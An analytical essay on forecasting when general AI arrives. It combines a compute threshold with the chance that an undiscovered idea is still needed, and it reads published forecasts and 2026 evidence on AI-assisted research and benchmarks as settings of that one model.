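The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model treats programming and "research taste" as separate research skills. It first extrapolates METR's time horizons, adjusting for changes in the supply of compute and researchers, to predict when AI could replace all of a company's programmers. It then tracks research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

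When a company is short of experiment compute, faster coding helps less and less once the chips are always busy, but better taste can keep speeding up research on the same chips because it makes each experiment more valuable. In the terms of the table above, AI labour with better taste is a better substitute for experiments.

The AI Futures Project asks whether better research taste could drive an intelligence explosion without better coding or more chips. In the median case it could not, because each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The project's earlier model left out the compute needed for experiments, and adding it pushed back the median date for automated coding by about a year.

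Once a user has set its parameters, this model also produces a smooth path. A missing idea can slow the path, for example by lengthening the time horizon required for automated coding, but the model has no date for the idea's discovery. Kokotajlo considered a closer approximation, in which new paradigms would have a percentage chance each year of changing the slope of the trend. That chance would be a discovery hazard. His median date for automated coding is now in mid-2028, which makes it more urgent to know how automated coders would affect that hazard.

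Kokotajlo expects AI systems built without the missing idea to greatly speed up the search for it. He thinks much larger versions of today's systems might automate nearly all AI research without learning continually or as efficiently as people do. Research would then speed up so much that the paradigm shifts needed for those abilities would soon follow.

### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have published several measures of how much their systems contribute to research, and Cunningham and colleagues collect many of them. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR's wider survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July that the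 share of its research compute spent on running coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

These figures are hard to compare. A self-reported gain is an opinion, and people have overestimated such gains before. Lines of code measure how much engineers produce, which may not reflect how fast they learn. The share of research compute measures what OpenAI pays for, and a share that started tiny could still be small after rising a hundredfold.

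Anthropic's comparison of research decisions comes closest to measuring taste. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, while models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. That is progress on the skill that matters most in the AI Futures model. But choosing well at a decision point in a project is different from thinking of a project nobody has thought of, and none of these measures counts new ideas.

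*Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) compared people with AI agents working on their own in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contestants that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then measured how much an agent can spend before people would have achieved the same improvement for the same money. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. Newer systems did, and the best achieved more than people would have for the same money, up to about $3,000 of spending.

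After that, spending more money on the agents achieved very little. METR compares them to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They strip those branches quickly and cheaply, and then another day of picking or another picker of the same height adds almost nothing.

The contest suits this kind of measurement because progress in it is steady and easy to check. METR points out that the method works badly where progress comes in occasional breakthroughs after months of effort. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about a missing idea, but it does weigh against assuming that every extra dollar spent on AI labour adds the same chance of finding one.

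### A test on open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research closer to what finding a missing idea would require. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and chips for experiments. A researcher from each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

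The agents did all the engineering, with human help on only one software bug. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not the main problem. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so giving up early left them with the least interesting one.

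AI reviewers had also pointed out to the agents many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent changed its basic approach after the first ten hours, and each finished with more than half of its credit unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which could do better.

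Rejecting hypotheses too early is especially harmful in a search for a missing idea. Some good ideas look useless in small tests, so an agent that drops every hypothesis after a weak first result could discard the right one. Running more copies of the same model may not help, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if each improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to a larger one.

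They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On past data, the index rises by about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, effort also rises about 2.7-fold, which in their central case is enough for another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The threshold for each efficiency gain to lead to another of the same size is therefore about 15% per point.

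Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported for the slightly earlier Mythos Preview, it rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that the loop did not sustain itself during that time, though it seems to be getting stronger.

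The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If that estimate is right and research inputs grew as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% gain. But if productivity only doubled, which is the top of METR's survey range, the gain was about 4% per point, below both thresholds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and that progress can be fast without a self-amplifying loop.

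A self-sustaining loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the missing idea sooner. A single tenfold increase in useful research would raise the hazard of finding it even if nothing accelerated after that, and a loop could sustain itself on improvements that bring the idea no closer.

In Cunningham and colleagues' example of the second case, training a system involves two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they make that step free, the total cost falls by only half, so progress would look spectacular for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a program run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

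### Whether the idea is within reach

Kokotajlo's argument holds only if AI systems can find the missing idea by the kind of search they do well. They are good at trying many variations on a problem with a clear score. Such a search might have found the transformer, and it might also find a principle of learning from few examples, if small experiments are enough to reveal it.

Cunningham and colleagues generally expect AI systems to be worse at major breakthroughs than at measurable improvements. But they allow that a system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that keeps learning after release, which is almost exactly what Sutskever says is missing.

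Automated engineering could also matter more than it seems, if Benson-Tilsen's opponent is right that the work of implementing ideas has slowed AI more than a shortage of ideas has. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did that kind of work well. In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) also finds some reason to believe that new models achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have achieved at any expense. A failure by this year's agents is therefore weak evidence that next year's will fail too.

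AI systems may struggle to find the missing idea because there may be no score for them to improve. If a proper test takes months, a researcher has to judge early on whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the test is. The agents failed at this judgment. The idea is also less likely to be easy to find if people have tried the obvious variations for decades without finding it.

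A forecaster can assign a probability to each side of this disagreement. Suppose that the reach of AI systems stays the same, and that if the idea is within it, they raise the discovery hazard in the running example tenfold, from 7% to 70% a year. If the idea is out of reach, the hazard stays at 7%.

| Chance that the idea is within reach | Median wait for the idea | Idea still missing in year 5 | Expected hazard if it is still missing then |
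|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9 years | 70% | 7% |
| 20% | 6.8 years | 57% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 37% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 1.0 year | 3% | 70% |

Even a 20% chance shortens the median wait by three years. At 50%, researchers will probably have the idea before compute reaches the threshold in year 5, so the wait for general AI depends mainly on compute.

The last column shows how quickly such optimism should fade. A forecaster who starts with a 50% chance that the idea is within AI systems' reach expects a hazard of 38.5% a year. If the systems then search for five years without finding it, that chance drops to about 4%, and the hazard falls most of the way back to 7%. The failed search is weaker evidence if each new generation of systems can reach further than the last.

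## Reading published forecasts as settings of one model

The joint model has so far assumed that an idea is missing. Forecasters on the compute side doubt that, and their doubt needs a number of its own. Let q be the probability that no idea is missing. In that case today's methods, with the ordinary improvements researchers keep making, are enough for general AI once training compute passes the threshold. With probability 1 − q, general AI also has to wait for the idea. The chance that it has arrived by year t is then

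F(t) = q × F_compute(t) + (1 − q) × F_idea(t) × F_compute(t)

If q is 1, only compute matters, and if q is 0, this reduces to the product formula. The table gives results for the running example, with the uncertain threshold in the last column.

| q | Median | Mean | 90% likely by | Median with uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 years | 15.1 years | year 33 | 12.9 years |
| 0.2 | 6.7 years | 13.1 years | year 30 | 11.9 years |
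| 0.5 | 5 years | 10.0 years | year 23 | 10.4 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | 7.0 years | year 10 | 9.1 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years | year 5 | 8.3 years |

In the running example, the median stays at year 5 once q exceeds about 0.29. If an idea is missing, there is a 30% chance that researchers have found it by year 5, and a q of 0.29 raises the total chance of general AI by then to 50%. So a forecaster who sees a 70% chance that an idea is missing has the same median as someone who is sure that none is. They still disagree about long waits, because the first forecaster sees a 10% chance that general AI takes more than 28 years.

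The cut-off at 0.29 exists only because the example fixes the compute date. With an uncertain threshold, the median falls gradually as q rises.

### Settings that reproduce published forecasts

Few forecasters state a q, but their results often imply one.

Of the published forecasts, Cotra's 2020 report relies most purely on compute for its dates. Epoch AI's review of published forecasts, with figures from 2022, summarises her result as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model reproduces this result if q is 1 and F_compute is her whole curve. Someone could instead read the 10% of weight that she did not assign to her biological comparisons as the chance that an idea is missing and nobody finds it this century, which would make q 0.9.

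Median Group built a model at the opposite extreme, in which general AI arrives once researchers have found enough insights. As Epoch AI describes the method, Median Group listed discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, and assumed that this rate will continue. Nobody knows how many insights are necessary, so the model uses a probability distribution for the fraction already found. The default is a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the number needed is very large. The result is a 4% chance of general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000.

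A short calculation roughly reproduces these figures. It assumes that insights have accumulated at a constant rate since 1945, that the forecast starts in 2017, and that the chance that more than n insights are necessary is proportional to n^−0.215. Each doubling of the number of insights then has about a 14% chance of completing the set, and the next doubling takes until 2089. This gives 4%, 8% and 15% for the same three years. The implied hazard is about 0.3% a year in 2017 and slowly falls because each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the joint model, Median Group's settings are a q of 0, a very low hazard, and compute that never causes a delay.

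If Cotra's curve describes the compute, Median Group's describes the ideas, and the two are independent, the chance of general AI by 2050 depends heavily on q. It is 47% when q is 1, 25% when q is 0.5, and 4% when q is 0.

The AI Futures Project's latest dates are far earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. They moved their dates earlier because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (with a range of 1.3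 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

They published that forecast less than fourteen months before the end of 2027, and two quite different settings fit it. If the hazard is 7% a year, q has to be at least 0.46, even if compute is certain to suffice in time. If q is 0, the hazard has to be above 61% a year. Kokotajlo argues that AI systems will quickly find whatever today's methods lack, which suggests that he would accept a low q for general AI itself and a very high hazard once research is automated.

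In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many of the people now shortening their timelines are catching up with evidence they should have used months ago.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports slower forecasts. To count as general AI, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The expert panel gives an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, give a median of 2047 on the same condition. The expert panel's two figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. With a constant hazard of 2.2% a year, q at 0, and enough compute within a few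 years, the model gives 41% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

The last row of the table covers Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043 include two about ideas and two about compute.

| Forecast | Result | q | Ideas | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | 47% by 2050, 78% by 2100 | 1, or 0.9 (inferred) | No separate condition (inferred) | Wide range of thresholds (stated) |
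| Median Group | 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100 | 0 (inferred) | Steady count of insights (stated), hazard about 0.3% and falling (inferred) | Never the obstacle (inferred) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researcher probably in 2027 | At least 0.46 at a 7% hazard (inferred) | Or a hazard above 61% with q at 0 (inferred) | Suffices by the end of 2027 (inferred) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | About 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 | 0 (inferred) | Constant hazard of 2.2% (inferred) | Suffices within a few years (inferred) |
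| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.4% by 2043 | 0 (stated) | 24% by 2043 (stated), hazard 1.4% (inferred) | 7% by 2043 (stated) |

The forecasts have different targets, so their results are only loosely comparable. More than one choice of settings can also fit the same forecast. The expert panel's probabilities for 2050 and 2100 are close to Cotra's, so a q of 1 and a curve like hers would fit the panel almost as well as a missing idea does. The panel's members probably hold a mixture of both views.

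People who hold the same forecast for different reasons should react differently to news. If chip production stalled for a decade, someone who holds the panel's forecast for Cotra's reasons should postpone it by about a decade, but someone who holds it because an idea is missing should hardly change it, unless cheaper experiments would make the idea easier to find.

### Estimating the hazard and the threshold

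The hazard is the least well-supported numerical input. Converting each forecast to a constant yearly rate gives 0.3% for Median Group, 0.5% for Davidson's central estimate of 8% by 2036, 1.4% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, and 2.2% for the expert panel. The January 2025 post's count of one major breakthrough between GPT-4 and o3 implies 50% a year. These rates are not all for the same event, but a forecaster can choose among published values that differ by a factor of more than 100.

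Counting past insights uses real data, but it only gives the rate of discovery, and only given a rule for what counts as an insight. The waiting time also depends on how many insights remain, which can't be read from the historical record. Median Group assumes a distribution for that number, and Epoch AI reports that the results are sensitive to it. The model also assumes a steady rate of discovery, which is doubtful. It is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. Epoch AI's staff gave the model 3% of their combined weight, against 50% for Cotra's.

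The count of recent breakthroughs is more relevant to current methods, but it contains only one event. If breakthroughs occur at random at a constant rate, observing one in two years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.013 to 2.8 breakthroughs a year.

Davidson's alternative was to compare general AI with other ambitious research goals. A forecast needs some outside information of this kind because, as Epoch AI points out in its guide to his report, dividing past successes by past attempts gives a zero chance of success next year. But the result then depends mostly on which comparison is chosen. A reader of the guide objected on LessWrong that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of building general AI, let alone to give it a probability that determines all the later ones. That objection goes too far, since anyone who gives a date already assumes some rate of success, but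 it is a fair warning against treating the rate as a measurement. The introduction to the report from Open Philanthropy presents the result as a starting point that a forecaster should adjust as evidence about the actual steps comes in.

Anchors for the compute threshold are easier to calculate but hardly more precise. Epoch AI puts the range in Cotra's report at 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP, from the low estimate based on a human lifetime to the high estimate based on evolution. At the running example's growth rate, compute takes 47 years to cross that range. Developers have already passed the bottom of the range without producing general AI, so anyone who is sure that no idea is missing can rule out the lowest thresholds. For anyone else, those thresholds could still be right, because a missing idea would also explain why general AI has not arrived.

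The AI Futures Project bases its threshold on performance instead of biology, and originally used METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, no amount of progress along the measured trend is enough, which is close to saying that an idea is missing.

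They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the part of that factor above 1 doubles and extrapolate to the level of an automated coder. Uplift is closer than a test score to what they want to predict, but the extrapolation still assumes that getting there requires no new idea.

### Estimating q

The nearest thing to a published estimate of q may be the weights that Epoch AI's staff gave to different forecasting models, based on how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially right. Cotra's compute-based model got half of the overall weight. Most of the rest went to models that extrapolate from history without looking at how AI works, and those give a large chance that general AI will take centuries. Epoch AI thinks the long tails of these forecasts most likely correspond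 to futures in which general AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. A weight on a model is not quite a probability that no idea is missing, but the weights show how far apart informed people were in 2022. The first three staff members listed gave Cotra's model 76%, 42% and 83%.

If general AI hasn't arrived when compute might have been enough, that is evidence about q. In the version with an uncertain threshold, a forecaster who starts with q at 50% and sees no general AI should lower it to 45% by year 5, 39% by year 8.3 and 29% by year 12. In year 15 q drops to zero, because training compute has then passed every threshold in the range. A real forecaster would not be so sure of the range, and could raise their estimate of the threshold instead of lowering q.

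Progress short of general AI is also evidence. AI 2027 describes a world in which no missing idea holds up progress, and it made checkable numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. At a steady 65%, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

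A scenario that ambitious could have done much worse, so the result is some evidence for a higher q. But the predictions mostly concern measures on which current methods were already improving. If an idea is missing, progress on those measures could continue at the same pace until it requires that idea.

### How far the benchmark results of 2026 should raise q

Several tests that AI systems failed about a year ago now barely distinguish between them. FrontierMath's hardest tier reached that point in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to a missing idea, because it tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best leading system scored about 0.5% when the test was released. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored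 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

How much such results should change q depends on how much more likely they are if no idea is missing. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(results | no idea missing) / P(results | idea missing)

A starting q of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4 that no idea is missing. If the results are twice as likely when no idea is missing as when one is, q rises to 0.33, and if they are five times as likely, it rises to 0.56. In the running example, a ratio of 1.64 is enough to lower the median from 6.7 years to 5. With the uncertain threshold, a ratio of 2 lowers it only from 11.9 years to 11.2.

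For mathematics the ratio should be close to 1, because people who think an idea is missing had little reason to expect models to fail there. Sutskever complained that models do brilliantly on problems they can practise, and models can practise mathematics because a program can often check the answers. Benchmark scores also tend to rise quickly whatever the reason. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and there is documented evidence that test questions have leaked into training data.

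ARC-AGI-3 should get a higher ratio, since learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment is much closer to what the insight side says is missing. The gap between the two scores shows that they depend a good deal on the software around the model. It is also unclear how much developers trained their systems for such environments. Learning a job over several months is still a much longer task than learning a game.

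For the year's benchmarks together, a ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable, which would raise a q of 0.2 to between 0.27 and 0.43. This is a judgement, and someone else could defend a higher figure. Giving each of three benchmarks its own ratio of 2 and multiplying would raise q to 0.67, but that would be a mistake because the same few models, trained in the same ways, produced all three results.

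Sceptics reply that all these tests measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that evaluators must choose tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones people are paid to solve. He compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

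This is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace, but the two do not directly contradict each other because they concern different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Even if he is right about the pace, slow growth in real tasks might only mean that the threshold is higher than people thought. An ability that did not improve at all while compute kept growing would be better evidence of a missing idea.

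New results in mathematics may matter more for the hazard than for q. In late November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to the same report, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof holds up, leaked answers can't explain it, because none existed. The result would then make it more likely that AI systems can find the missing idea, whether or not one of them could do general work without it. However, a system can use a proof checker to confirm that it has succeeded, and nobody has an equivalent test for a new principle of learning.

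### Multiplying many conditions

A forecaster who accepts two conditions can easily think of eight more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used ten and arrived at 0.4%, which they knew was far below the contest judges' estimates of about 10% to 45%. With ten conditions, each one has to be about 79% likely on average for the forecast to reach 10%, and about 93% likely for it to reach 50%.

They give the algorithms only a 60% chance mainly because easier problems have taken longer than experts expected. They list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive, and count 27 as too optimistic and four as still open. They conclude that early success in a field is weak evidence that its last problems will be solved.

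Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AI learning faster than people do at 40% because they expect feedback in many jobs to be slow and expensive, as it is for a self-driving car that has to learn partly on real roads. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could play 44 million games in nine hours because a computer can simulate the game and tell who has won.

A short calculation roughly reproduces their 16% chance of affordable computation. They estimate that computers are five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect hardware to improve by at most two within 15 years. The software would then have to run on about a thousandth of the computation they attribute to the brain. If the computation required follows a bell curve with an 80% chance of falling within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, the chance that it is this low is about 17%.

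Centring the curve on Carlsmith's much lower estimate for the brain would raise this factor to about 79%. The final answer would rise to only 2%, because the nine other factors still lower it.

The strongest objection to the method is that most of these conditions can make up for one another. Suppose general AI arrives if the total of five kinds of progress is large enough, and each independently has an even chance of delivering its expected share. The chance that all five do so is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if surpluses can cover shortfalls, and both are equally likely, the chance that the total is large enough is 50%. Better algorithms could reduce the need for cheap chips, and more capable AI could do useful work with worse robots. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the forecaster is still calculating the chance that every part delivers its own share.

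Critics also object that failing some of the conditions would only delay general AI, which could still arrive by 2043 if it were otherwise early enough. With a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance of finding the algorithms within 20 years is 4.6% a year. Multiplying by 40% for fast learning then has the same effect as adding a 14-year delay to every scenario. A ten-year delay would leave a 37% chance of having both by 2043, instead of 24%. The objection also applies to war, regulation, pandemics, depressions and delays caused by AI itself, which together cut the estimate to 38% of what it would otherwise be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that general AI could still arrive by 2043 after such an event. For depressions, for example, they combine a 10% chance of one occurring with a 50% chance that it pushes the arrival past 2043. But the 50% should depend on how much time is left when the depression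 comes.

They could answer that such a demanding target leaves little time to spare. They also expect important steps towards it by 2043, and consider transformative AI rather likely by 2100. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If that happens early, meeting one condition makes most of the others easier to meet, and multiplying ten moderate probabilities gives far too low an estimate.

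The joint model must pass the same test, and it does so only if brute force is infeasible and the distribution for the compute threshold accounts for how much compute the idea would save. A third condition belongs in the product only if general AI could not arrive by the date in question without it, however well everything else went.

### Whether a missing idea can defend any date

Someone who predicts a late arrival because an idea is missing can always say, when challenged, that nobody has found it yet. The charge is that a claim like this fits any date and so predicts nothing. It is a fair charge against the claim on its own. Adding numbers does not automatically help either, because different settings can give the same median. In the running example, all three of these have a median of 9.9 years:

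| q | Discovery hazard | Arrived by year 5 | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 30% | year 33 |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 37% | year 44 |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | 45% | year 97 |

A forecaster who commits to one row makes a forecast that later events can count against. Someone with a q of 0 and a hazard of 2% gives general AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by year 5. If it does arrive by then, that forecaster loses credibility by a factor of more than ten relative to someone who was sure that compute would be enough. Compute forecasters can also avoid being proved wrong by raising the threshold and predicting a later date, as Moravec did.

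The prediction that an AI researcher will arrive in 2027 can be tested fairly early. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that no idea is missing for that milestone. She thinks the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 is 80% if no idea is missing and 20% if one is. If 2028 ends without it and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, her 60% should fall to 27%. thezvi would find that outcome surprising but not shocking, which suggests a smaller change. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration, so even one clear result would be useful.

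The claim that an idea is missing can be tested before general AI arrives only if its supporters say which ability is missing and how much compute will fail to produce it. Sutskever's version comes close, since people could observe whether an AI learns a new job from a small amount of practice. If ordinary improvements produce that ability, his supporters should be less confident about the next idea they call missing. If somebody has declared three ideas indispensable and all three have turned out to be unnecessary, Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives an 80% chance that the fourth is unnecessary too. That is probably too high, because the remaining limits are likely to be the harder ones.
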